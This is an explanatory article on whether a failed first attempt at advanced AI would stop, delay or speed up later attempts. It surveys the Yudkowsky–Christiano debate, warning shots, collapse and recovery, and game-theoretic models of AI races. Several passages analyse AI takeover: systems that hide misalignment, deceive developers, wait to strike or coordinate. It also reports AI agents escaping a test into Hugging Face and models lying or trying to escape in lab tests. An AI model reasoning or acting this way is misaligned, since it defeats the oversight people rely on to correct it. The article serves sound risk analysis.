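# Whether a failed first attempt at advanced AI would prevent or change later attempts

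## What counts as a failed first attempt, and how it could affect the next

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, including systems far beyond any person. Companies, mostly American and Chinese, are trying to build it. An attempt is a sustained effort by a firm, a state or a whole industry to build and use advanced AI by a given approach. It fails if it falls well short of its aim or causes serious harm. Nobody knows how such a failure would affect later attempts. It might stop them for decades, or it might make the people behind them hurry. No case has yet run from start to finish, so all the evidence is indirect.

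The answer matters to two different kinds of plan. The first relies on learning from mistakes. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes such a plan for alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The essay, which covers early advanced systems, acknowledges that developers may not solve alignment and proposes that they focus on noticing a misaligned model and correcting course, much as bumpers keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. This works only if a developer that catches a misaligned model still has the staff, money, legal permission and physical control to train a better one.

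The other sort works by frightening people. A warning shot is a visible, survivable AI failure that gives evidence of a larger danger, and some people who want AI slowed or stopped expect one to win others over. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes supposed allies in AI safety saying again and again that "we just have to hope for warning shots", and calls this hope callous and mistaken. A scare helps only if it lasts long enough to change what the next developer does.

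### Four kinds of failure

Failures differ in how much they leave standing.

- A disappointment: the systems do not deliver and the money leaves. A company might spend a fortune on data centres for an AI that would replace office staff, only for customers to find that they still need the staff and for lenders to turn down the next request.
- A contained accident: real harm occurs, but people and institutions carry on. In July 2026 AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) left a test at OpenAI and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, a repository for AI models and datasets, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.
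- A disaster that damages society's capacity to build: a pathogen designed with AI help might kill so many technicians that nobody can keep power stations and chip factories running.
- A terminal failure, after which humans make no more decisions: AI systems might carry out a takeover, gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes, with nobody left who could dislodge them.

Failures are more usually sorted by cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, reserves the word "accident" for unintentional failures, such as the crash of the Mariner 1 spacecraft because of one missing hyphen. It separates these from misuse, where a person does harm deliberately, and from misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intent. Any of these causes can produce a contained accident in the broader sense of the word. But the cause still affects the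 next attempt, because engineers can correct a typo and try again with the same design, whereas a system that knowingly disobeys gives them reason to doubt how they built it.

A disaster becomes a terminal failure when people can no longer decide what happens afterwards. Survivors of a collapse, meaning a global loss of most industry and government, might rebuild and might one day try AI again. After a terminal failure, people could be alive and even comfortable but have no say. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* distinguishes the point of no return from extinction because people could pass that point without noticing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control expects control to slip away gradually, without the blinking red lights and blackout familiar from films.

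A United Nations scientific panel describes loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Such a situation can be brief and local, but it becomes permanent when it destroys the means of correction. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) recounts a small-scale example from spaceflight. In November 1982, engineers on Earth sent new battery software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars, and the update overwrote the code that pointed the antenna. The mistake was ordinary, but the engineers needed the antenna to correct it, and the lander never received another instruction.

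### Five effects on later attempts

The most extreme effect is foreclosure, in which the failure leaves nobody able, permitted or willing to try again for a very long time. A ruined chip industry, a worldwide ban or a general belief that advanced AI cannot work would each be enough to cause it. Delay is milder, and means that much the same attempt happens later. Redirection means that later attempts have a different design, a different leader or different rules. A failure may also make no lasting difference, or it may cause acceleration, in which the next attempt comes sooner or with more funding than it would have without the failure.

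It is hard to judge what would have happened without the failure. A second attempt does not prove that the failure had no effect, since somebody might otherwise have made that attempt years earlier. People living through a delay can also mistake it for a permanent end to attempts. Funding for AI has dried up and returned before, and a researcher whose career ended during one of these slumps, known as AI winters, could reasonably have thought the field was finished.

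The effect also depends on whose attempts one counts. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That delays Anthropic's own attempt, but if no competitor waits, the date when somebody first builds advanced AI may hardly change, and a competitor that wins customers during the delay will have more money for its own attempt.

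### How a failure reaches the next attempt

A failure can affect later attempts by changing five things: beliefs about the danger, the payoffs of competing, the available money and equipment, laws and institutions, and technical knowledge.

Changing people's beliefs may be the least dependable way for a failed first attempt to affect later ones, though it looks like the simplest. A reader's comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the essayist Gwern, who wrote after Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in 2023 that a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. The same event can look like a preview of catastrophe to one person and a minor, easily patched bug to another. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), which argues for an immediate halt to frontier AI, lists what an event needs to prompt effective action. Among other things, it must come early enough,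 provoke a gut reaction, happen fast, surprise people, appear to be caused by AI, and turn them against further development.

The reaction to an attack does not depend only on the amount of technical damage. Hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 a ransomware attack reached only the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, but the company suspended its pipeline, which led to petrol queues, panic buying and direct involvement by the White House.

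People also disagree about how far opinion has to move. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* counts a warning shot as convincing only if more than half of policymakers come to want AI development stopped. Changing one firm's testing or one country's law would take a much smaller shift. A disappointing first attempt, by contrast, suggests that AI is weak, so people may fear it less just as they stop paying for it.

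Even badly frightened developers may continue if they would lose more by stopping. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models two rivals racing to finish first, who would both suffer any catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. He concludes that warning shots will not deter them, because the winner's prize is as large as before. This conclusion depends on his assumption that second place is worth almost nothing. If it were worth more, the rivals would have more reason to heed a warning. Still, people in the industry do reason roughly this way. KTVU reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the November delay in an essay that also rejected a full stop, partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first.

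Investors can react much faster than public opinion changes. On 20 November 2026 a sell-off in AI shares took 3.7% off the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and 10.7% off an index of chip makers. The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* traced the fall partly to worries that the industry's spending was unjustified, and partly to election wins by candidates who want to slow data centre construction. Anthropic had gone public the day before, raising $81 billion. Its shares fell 8.5% but still closed above the offer price.

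A single bad day like that does not take back money a developer has already raised. It makes the next funding round more expensive, so it may not affect an actual attempt for months or years. If a developer goes bankrupt, its chips and buildings go to whoever buys them, quite possibly another developer at a low price. But if a disaster destroys the equipment itself, renewed investor confidence will not replace it.

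Laws and institutions matter because they can outlast the public mood that produced them. A crisis makes it easier to pass new policy, and the proposals that pass tend to be ones that already existed. Some scholars are drafting theirs now. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that borrows from nuclear liability law and from the systems for reporting and investigating incidents in nuclear power and aviation. Rules like these would mostly change the next attempt by letting it go ahead on new terms. A ban could prevent another attempt for as long as states enforced it everywhere that had the chips.

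A failed attempt can also produce technical knowledge. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that developers can still learn from failures short of an existential one; they might catch AI systems attempting a takeover and study what happened. How much they learn depends on what evidence they can recover. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was to enter orbit, and investigators could offer only a best guess at the cause. They suspected that a leaky valve had let fuel and oxidizer vapours build up in the feed lines, and that the mixture exploded when the engine restarted. Knowledge also spreads to people who had no part in the failure, because when an accident reveals how capable a system is, every rival learns that this level of capability is achievable.

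One event can push these channels in opposite directions. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* works through a case in which somebody uses an AI system to make a pathogen that causes a severe pandemic. Mass death would frighten people, which should increase opposition to AI. But investigators might never establish that AI was involved. The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved, and the incriminating conversations with an AI model might be gone or scattered across several accounts and companies. Meanwhile, doctors would be using AI against the disease, giving governments and investors a reason to invest more in AI. Officials dealing with the emergency would have little attention left for AI law, while developers kept working at close to their old pace.

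Fear makes a halt more likely, financial incentives make it less likely, and the governments that would have to impose one are occupied with other matters. These are judgements rather than measurements: the essay grades each hypothetical event as a pass, a fail or uncertain on each requirement, and its writers already wanted a halt without waiting for a disaster. They can point to one large precedent, COVID-19, which caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, yet societies have since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic.

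### Whose first attempt

It is hard to identify a "first" attempt at advanced AI when so many developers are building it. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, topped an index of language-model capability for roughly a year. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, reports that no model since has led for as long. The next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. From February 2024 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. If the leading model had failed badly at any point in that period, some developer would have released a better one within a few months.

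A single failure can end a firm while everyone else carries on. *Irretrievability* gives the example of a shoe company whose founders can redesign the shoe as often as they like but have only one chance at the start-up. The Mars Observer probe was likewise the only chance for the scientists who had staked part of their careers on it. For humanity, its failure was an expensive setback, and other people could launch more probes.

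The failure of an approach can affect more developers than the failure of a single company. Nearly all the leading developers train large language models by broadly similar methods, so a fault found in one company's system may be present in the others. A dozen seemingly independent attempts could then amount to one. Similarly, if the method stops producing progress, it does so for everyone who uses it, and the surviving companies have to look for another design.

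The kind of first attempt that worries people most is the "first critical try", a phrase Eliezer Yudkowsky used in *AGI Ruin* to mean the first time an AI able to overpower humanity runs in conditions where it could do so. This could come after dozens of commercial releases. OpenAI had released many models by the time its agents broke into Hugging Face, but humanity had not yet made its first critical try.

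No single kind of evidence covers all of this. General arguments can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often to expect it. Formal models show what would follow if rivals had the goals the modeller assumes. The histories of nuclear power and other older technologies show how societies reacted to real disasters, but none of those technologies could pursue a plan of its own. Past slumps in AI followed disappointments and involved no catastrophe. Statistics on accidents and failed projects draw on many cases, nearly all of them small. Surveys and crisis exercises record what people expect to do, and people are often wrong about that. The incidents of 2026 involve AI itself and actual decisions, but they are too recent to show which effects will last.

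## Arguments over whether there would be a second attempt

The best-known argument that a failed first attempt would also be the last comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He and Nate Soares, president of MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, made the same case to a wider public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument applies only to failures that end in an AI takeover. If a developer went bankrupt, or its agents broke into somebody's servers, plenty of people would still be free to try again.

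The argument runs as follows:

- Developers can safely test their alignment methods only on AI systems too weak to overpower people.
- The first system strong enough to overpower people is in a situation no earlier system has been in, so a method that passed every test may still fail.
- If the method fails at that point, the AI takes over, and nobody is left to correct the mistake.

### From safe tests to a system that could win

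Developers usually correct an AI system by letting it fail. A training program repeatedly scores the system's output and adjusts the system to make bad results rarer. Yudkowsky points out that this cannot work for takeovers, because a system that killed its operators would leave nobody to record the bad score. So developers have to train the system while it is too weak to do great harm even if it is misaligned, and its good behaviour has to continue once it is capable of such harm.

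In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy to illustrate the shift from testing an AI while people can still stop it to relying on it when they can't. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of your town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up and deny him the job, so you have learned little about what he would do with an army. Developers could try to trick an AI into believing it had the equivalent of an army. But an AI that isn't smart enough to spot fake weapons is a different system from one that can build real ones.

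Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a long run of successful tests does not guarantee success under new conditions. They give the example of Newton's mechanics, which made very accurate predictions in many areas. If someone had relied on it to send a package to a distant planet at close to the speed of light, the package would not have arrived. There were only tiny hints of the problem in advance, such as a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator who refused permission because of that discrepancy would have seemed absurd, even though the decision was correct.

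Some problems may not appear in weak systems at all. For example, an AI has to be fairly capable before it can deceive its developers by behaving well on purpose. Yudkowsky guesses, for lack of better information, that about half of all serious alignment problems appear before this kind of deception and half after it. Developers would then encounter the later half in systems that can already hide them. If even a few serious problems appear after deception does, developers cannot conclude that a system is safe because it passes their tests.

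The claim that failure is final requires the AI to win completely. In the scenario Yudkowsky usually gives, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then gets an unsuspecting person to mix the proteins, which produces microscopic machines that kill everybody at once. Many people find this far-fetched, but any takeover that people could not reverse would support the argument equally well. A commenter on *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky's 2026 essay on the same theme, suggested calling a try critical if making it is likely to prevent further tries. Under this definition, sending a spacecraft to deflect an asteroid is not critical if there is time to see it miss and send another.

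Yudkowsky thinks developers can't avoid the problem by building only weak, safe systems, because competitors would build dangerous ones anyway. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, restraint by the leaders would only delay the problem unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere.

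Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. He expects that people would work out which ideas succeed if they had a century and unlimited retries. He compares the present to the first decades of neural networks, when most researchers used sigmoids, a complicated and fragile kind of function. They eventually found that a far simpler function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, worked much better. He fears that developers will still be using similarly complicated and fragile alignment methods when they make the first critical try.

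None of this makes disaster likely by itself. Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, gives the example of drinking from a new bottle of water. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker could never learn from the mistake, but nobody worries because this is so improbable. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time by practising under similar enough conditions, as they did for the moon landing. The pessimistic conclusion depends on the claim that tests on weak systems are not similar enough to the real conditions, and most of the dispute is about that claim.

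### What Christiano's reply denies

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Christiano accepts that there is a first critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn from failures before it. They can, for instance, build small models of alignment failures and work toward standards they cannot yet meet for understanding a system's internal workings.

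Christiano also disputes how new the situation would be. Yudkowsky describes a drastic jump from low intelligence to high, but Christiano sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that requires one, since developers can keep training a system as its ability gradually rises. He expects that by the time an AI could overpower everybody with tiny machines, somewhat weaker AIs will already have either killed people in more ordinary ways or greatly sped up research, including alignment research.

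He thinks it matters less than Yudkowsky suggests that some problems appear only after an AI has learned to deceive. Researchers can study deception in advance, and if they solve it, they can then see the remaining problems and work on those. If they don't solve it, they lose regardless of the other problems. This assumes they would know they had solved deception, which is hard to confirm because a good enough deceiver gives the same answers as an honest system.

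Christiano agrees that powerful AI could irreversibly disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and he does not deny that a failure with a takeover-capable system would be the last attempt. He disputes how likely the first try is to fail. Despite his reputation as the optimist in this exchange, he is pessimistic about developers' incentives. They can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before pushing ahead. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, though not so much harder for science.

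Readers were still arguing in 2026 about whether Christiano had described Yudkowsky's position fairly. *AGI Ruin* says that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. One commenter on *Irretrievability* thought the real disagreement was over how much of what developers learn from weak systems still applies to strong ones, and that the essay's arguments could not settle it. A defender replied that Yudkowsky had always asked whether developers would learn enough, and that his critics argued only that developers would learn something.

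Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, made the fullest case that much of what people learn from earlier AI systems would carry over to later ones, in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He uses many generations of "Bobs" to represent successive systems. Early Bobs do small office tasks, later ones manage teams, and one might become mayor of a town and then governor of a province. For the disaster to come as a surprise, every Bob would have to hide its true intentions perfectly while still failing at other jobs, which Barak finds highly unlikely. He grants that people might explain away a series of growing failures, but then humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

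Yudkowsky responded that gradual progress does not remove the gap. However small the steps, he argued, developers at some point move from failures they can observe and survive to failures that kill them, and their methods must work both before and after that point. A commenter conceded that the two situations differ but asked whether the difference matters, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

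Abstract argument cannot settle whether aligning an AI is like keeping a machine working after it is moved. The reason for doubt is that a hostile AI gains nothing by rebelling when it would lose, and may gain everything by rebelling when it would win. A machine moved to Australia has no such incentive to break. Progress may also not stay gradual. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes AI improving steadily and predictably until it can do research on its own, then jumping to something far beyond people.

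Barak asked what evidence from present systems would change his opponents' minds. One wanted models to score almost zero on tests for bad behaviour they can already avoid, such as lying in their written reasoning or deleting whole codebases. This commenter would also accept a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, instead. Another warned that driving a measured failure rate towards zero can feel like progress when it isn't. Developers could at least check for both kinds of evidence before a critical try.

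### Whether one moment decides everything

The argument is easiest to picture with a single AI that could defeat everybody alone. Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure no such system ever exists, by keeping power spread out and defences strong. But he describes other ways in which AI systems could end up with the power to take over:

- Several AIs could win if they worked together, and they are able to coordinate.
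- Several AIs could leave people powerless by all grabbing power within a short period, without any plan between them.
- The same thing could happen over a long period, through separate grabs for power that people fail to notice or undo.

People have the most room for another attempt if AI escapes are spread out. If one AI escapes in one country and another escapes elsewhere six months later, people have half a year to regain control and learn from the first escape. If the escapes are days apart, they may not have time to do either. Carlsmith considers a group of coordinating AIs harder to rule out than a lone AI, because defending against a powerful AI hacker or army will probably require other powerful AIs. Those defenders could become part of the danger, but to coordinate they would have to be able to communicate, which developers could try to prevent.

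Getting the first critical try right doesn't end the risk, since somebody will go on to build a stronger system. If each new system had an independent 1% chance of taking over, the chance that none of a hundred systems would do so is about 37%. Humanity has a lasting chance of survival only if the risk shrinks quickly from one system to the next or people stop building new ones.

### Whether a weaker AI would attack and fail

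Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI will try to take over and fail in a way that lets people learn from it and change course before the critical try. In *Will there be warning shots?*, also from the book's supplement, they argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not blunder and let people shut it down. They also don't expect harm to grow in proportion to ability, and they point out that primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon.

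On this view, only a narrow range of ability would produce a useful failure. A less able AI would misbehave too feebly to alarm anybody, and a more able one would win. Even an AI within the range might see that it would probably lose, and wait. A commenter on Barak's review made a stronger version of the argument, in which hostile AIs need much less ability to hide reliably than to win. Researchers could then study only the AIs too clumsy to hide, and would have to trust that the lessons applied to AIs far better at deception.

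But if the AI waits, its developers might retrain or replace it, or a rival AI with different goals might take over first. Another commenter in the same discussion thought that an AI with a 10% chance of winning might attack anyway, because its chances would only get worse as stronger systems arrived. If the AI expects later models to share its goals, however, it can leave the takeover to them. Barak doubts that a model would both care only about taking over the world and identify so closely with models several generations later.

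An AI might also attack because it misjudges its chances. Working out whether it can defeat humanity is extremely difficult, so if there are many AIs, some will get it wrong, and the one that most overestimates its chances will attack first.

A toy simulation shows how strong this effect could be. In it, a thousand hostile AIs hide while each estimates how many years it must prepare to have an 80% chance of victory. The correct answer is ten years, which is also the average of their estimates. The standard deviation is two years, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between eight and twelve. Each AI attacks once its estimated preparation time has passed. Most would have waited roughly long enough, but in repeated runs the first attack came most often at around 3.8 years, and never close to ten.

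With only ten AIs, the most common time was about 7.5 years. Each AI is as likely to guess too high as too low, so the chance that none guesses too low, and therefore that none attacks early, is one in eight with three AIs and about one in a thousand with ten.

A more elaborate version of the simulation released the AIs one after another over five years. The preparation time a model needed fell from ten years for the earliest to one for the latest, and the standard deviation of the models' estimates of that time fell from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The hostile AIs managed a well-timed attack when the simulation covered 50 years and the preparation time fell from 100 years to one, because later, more accurate models were ready while the early, overconfident ones were still preparing. Lowering the starting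 preparation time from 100 years to 70 made the first attack premature again.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends most on the assumption that the AIs make their mistakes independently. Millions of running copies might all come from a handful of models trained in similar ways. If they all shared the same error, there would in effect be only one guess, and the chance of a guess being too low would fall from near certainty to even. The simulation also assumes no sudden leap in ability, and it cannot show whether anyone would recognise a premature attack as one. Still, it makes it less plausible that every hostile AI would wait, at least in a world with many different ones.

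A warning could also come without a hostile AI. A friendly but badly flawed system could kill people by mistake, or a person with grand plans and too much faith in AI could launch an attack that fails. Such events seem more likely than a failed AI rebellion, but they are weaker evidence about one, because people can reasonably conclude that they need more accurate systems or better-behaved users.

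### Whether a shock would change minds

A failed AI takeover would leave people able to prevent the next one, but they would still have to act. One commenter on *Irretrievability* was very sceptical that a failed attempt would lead to lasting protection against later ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares share some of that doubt. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they recall that people around 2010 used to say the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". Each case came in its least worrying form, as rare behaviour in a contrived set-up. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the next time, when an AI tries a little harder, people will treat it as old news. They wrote this in August 2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's delay in training, so it is not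 evidence of how people respond to incidents outside the laboratory.

People might draw the wrong lesson from a larger disaster. After a pandemic created with AI, AI companies could blame whoever had misused their systems and ask to build better AI quickly for defence. If a terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies could say that a smarter AI would have recognised the trick.

The public could also fail to recognize that an AI caused the disaster. In a hypothetical case, an AI running intensive-care equipment decides that its patients would suffer less if they were dead, and kills several thousand of them across many hospitals by different means. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and one family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the connection, much of the public has settled on an explanation or stopped following the story,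 and some commentators are asking whether those patients should have been on life support at all.

Yudkowsky and Soares' main historical example is COVID-19. Biosecurity experts had warned for years that a laboratory might leak a dangerous virus, and were especially worried about experiments that make viruses deadlier. Some researchers thought the pandemic might have begun with a leak. Even a small chance of that seems reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments, which few scientists carry out. Yet as of August 2025 the work continued around the world with few restrictions, and the subject had become more partisan. Christiano drew a similar lesson. In 2019 he gave humanity about even odds of rising to a great new challenge, and the pandemic lowered his confidence.

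Others expect a clear AI attack to provoke a fierce, even excessive, reaction. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades. Many people already distrust AI, and they may not care whether a company describes a killing as a rebellion or a glitch. They might forget one confusing incident, but a series of increasingly competent attacks would be harder to ignore.

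Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson from the same attacks. The United States went on to overthrow the government of Iraq, which had little to do with 11 September, because some officials had already wanted to and now had an excuse. They think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on far more powerful AI in the same way, provided that people in several governments already wanted one. Both sides accept that a shock can lead to enormous political effort. Where that effort goes depends on who has a proposal ready, and that person could as easily want a crash programme to build defensive AI as a ban.

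Engineers also have to learn something from a shock, or they will repeat the mistake in the next attempt. After a fire killed the three crew members of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to worn insulation on a wire near a leaking coolant line, and found that pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made the fire worse. Fifteen of the next sixteen missions succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that when an AI system misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare but never finds the underlying cause.

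Barak thinks that contrast is too sharp. Nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows either, which is why people keep finding security holes in it, but its engineers still manage to improve it. The comparison holds for visible faults, but retraining is a poor remedy for an AI that hides its faults, because it may only teach the AI to hide them better.

### If people survive a collapse

An AI that succeeded in taking over would presumably not let survivors build rival AIs. But a pandemic made with AI's help, or a takeover attempt that failed after doing enormous damage, could cause a collapse and leave the survivors free to run their own affairs. The question is then whether they could build advanced AI again.

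Research on other catastrophes is fairly encouraging about civilisation's ability to recover. In a 2020 analysis, Luisa Rodriguez thought it unlikely that humanity would die out as a direct result of a collapse, even one that killed more than nine in ten people. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilisation would probably recover even from very heavy losses, though he worried about the supply of easily reached coal. But advanced AI needs much more than a functioning civilisation, and some of what it needs would be far easier to replace than the rest.

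There would probably be enough people left for a second attempt. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million, slightly fewer than live in Germany today. They would be scattered, and without modern farming most of them would have to grow food. A society like that could support blacksmiths and doctors long before it could support specialists in chip manufacture.

Libraries would preserve a good deal of science, but people carry much practical knowledge in their heads. In the 2000s the United States, a rich country at peace, struggled for years to remake Fogbank, a secret warhead material it had produced in the 1980s, because it had kept few records and almost all the experienced staff had left. Knowledge about AI might survive better than most. The main ideas behind language models fit into a fairly small number of papers, and people all over the world have downloaded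 complete copies of models. The drives holding those copies will eventually fail, so somebody would have to keep copying them.

Early industry ran on coal close to the surface, and miners have already taken much of it. Some large open-pit mines still have plenty, and survivors could also use charcoal, as some Brazilian ironworks do today, or hydroelectric dams. Their progress would probably be slower and more confined to places with forests or rivers. Metals would be less of a problem, because the steel and copper in abandoned cities are already refined and easier to reach than underground ore.

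Chips would be the hardest part to rebuild. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and it depends on thousands of suppliers. Survivors could not restart that industry with only textbooks and basic equipment, but they might find chips that still worked. A community with an intact data centre and a hydroelectric dam could run an old model, and perhaps train it further, until the equipment wore out.

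A second attempt could therefore come within a few years, if survivors used salvaged chips, or much later, if their descendants had to rebuild the chip industry first. It took nearly 250 years to get from James Watt's steam engine to GPT-4. People who already knew what they were trying to build might take less time, although they would start with less coal than Watt's generation had.

A long delay could make the later attempt safer. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* describes two difficulties, a shortage of time and the lack of a second chance, and calls either one a terrifying challenge by itself. A collapse would ease the shortage of time. Theorists could work on alignment for generations without a rival about to overtake them, if society could spare them from producing food. Survivors might also remember what AI had done and insist on caution.

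But their descendants would still have only one critical try, and they might know less about the first failure than people would have known the day after it, because the records would have been on servers that no longer worked. They would have the old papers on how to train powerful models, so once they could make good chips in quantity, they might move through the weaker systems very quickly, with little time to test each one.

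An attempt with salvaged chips looks even more dangerous. Hungry, sick or warring survivors would have strong reasons to use any AI that might help them, and few institutions could stop them. They would lack the resources to train a new model from scratch, so they would probably start with one saved from before the collapse. If that model had caused the disaster, it would still have the same fault.

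## Models of rivals who race under a shared danger

If people survive a failed attempt and still have the equipment, someone has to decide whether to try again, usually while a competitor is making the same decision. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this situation. The models leave out elections, grief and personal grudges, and most of their numbers are invented, but they show which assumptions lead to which conclusions. They give different answers on whether a frightening accident would slow a race.

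The bleakest conclusion is Tan's claim that warning shots will not deter rivals. It follows from a few lines of algebra.

### Why the size of the disaster drops out

In Tan's model, two rivals can each deploy an advanced AI, meaning put it into use, and the first deployment ends the race. The result depends on five quantities:

- V is the value of the prize if the AI works as intended.
- I is what the first to deploy spends on doing so.
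- π is the probability that the AI is safe.
- D is the damage each rival suffers if it isn't.
- S is the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second.

The leader, who deploys first, has an expected payoff of (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I. It gets its share of the prize, (1 − S)V, if the AI is safe, which has probability π. It suffers damage D if the AI is unsafe, and it pays the cost I either way. The follower's expected payoff is SπV − (1 − π)D. It gets the remaining share of the prize, SV, if the AI is safe, and it pays no cost, but it suffers the same damage if the AI is unsafe because the disaster would be global.

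Each rival deploys once leading is better than following. To find that point, set the two payoffs equal. The term (1 − π)D appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves the preemption threshold, the value of the prize at which deploying first becomes better than waiting:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The size of the disaster is not in this formula. It does affect a second threshold, above which the leader can expect to gain from deploying rather than lose:

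V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In that range a rival deploys even though it expects a loss, because it would lose more by letting the other side go first.

Suppose that deployment costs 100, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and second place is worth nothing. The preemption threshold is then 125, whatever the damage. If the damage would be 500, deployment pays only when the prize is worth more than 250. If the damage would be 1,000, the prize has to exceed 375. Doubling the damage therefore widens the suicide region from 125 to 250, and the rivals still deploy at the same point. (Tan's paper subtracts the thresholds in the opposite order, which reverses the sign, but it draws the same conclusion.)

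With a prize of 200 and damage of 500, the leader expects to lose 40 and the follower 100. If neither deployed, neither would lose anything. With damage of 1,000, the expected losses rise to 140 and 200. The leader still loses 60 less than the follower, so each rival has the same incentive to go first as before.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country can avoid a nuclear war by not striking first, so it has more reason to hold back if the war would be more destructive. But a developer that doesn't deploy its AI still faces the danger if its rival deploys a similar system. Tan also points out that the United States and China sped up their AI work in 2024 and 2025, just as researchers were warning most loudly about the danger. That fits his model, but it would also have happened if the people in charge didn't believe the warnings.

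### What an accident changes besides the size of the danger

Tan treats a warning shot mainly as news that a disaster would be worse than people had thought (a higher D). An accident can also show that the AI is less likely to be safe, which lowers π, and π does appear in the preemption threshold. If both rivals lower their estimate of π from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold doubles from 125 to 250. A prize of 200 is above the old threshold but below the new one, so before the accident both rivals had reason to deploy, and now both have reason to wait.

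The wait would probably end too soon. If the damage would be 500, deployment is now worthwhile only when the prize exceeds 1,000, but the rivals will still deploy once it passes 250. A prize that grew by a quarter each year would reach 250 in one year. Safety research would also lower the threshold again by making the AI more likely to be safe. In Tan's formula for this research, raising the probability of safety from 0.4 back to 0.8 takes about two-thirds as long as it took to raise it from zero to 0.8.

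An accident can also change V, the value of the prize. If it reveals that AI is more capable than people realised, and V rises from 110 to 130, the rivals will deploy when they would otherwise have waited. If customers don't want the product and V falls from 200 to 100, both rivals stop. So in this model, a product that disappoints customers can stop a race that would continue after a deadly accident, if people learned from the accident only that D is large.

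The calculation changes again if each rival thinks it is the more careful one. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap", and he cites public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of the attitude. If second place is worth nothing, the threshold becomes:

V = (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

Here π_self is a rival's estimate of the chance that its own AI would be safe, and π_rival is its estimate for the other side's AI. The following table shows the threshold for a developer that faces damage of 500 and a deployment cost of 100.

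| Situation | Estimate of own safety | Estimate of rival's safety | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any accident | 0.8 | 0.7 | 62.5 |
| The rival has an accident | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| The developer has an accident itself | 0.6 | 0.7 | 250 |
| An accident discredits a method both use | 0.4 | 0.3 | 125 |

A threshold of zero means that the developer would deploy even if the prize were worthless, just to keep the other side from going first. Suppose two companies both start with the beliefs in the first row, and one has an accident. That company becomes far more cautious while its competitor hurries, so the next attempt comes from the competitor, and sooner than it would have without the accident.

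This assumes that the first company blames itself and the second learns nothing about its own product. But the first might blame a careless contractor, and the second might notice that it trains its AI in much the same way as the first. If both decide that the shared method is at fault, both slow down. News that raises only D speeds up developers who think they are the safer ones. With the beliefs in the first row, doubling the damage to 1,000 also lowers the threshold to zero.

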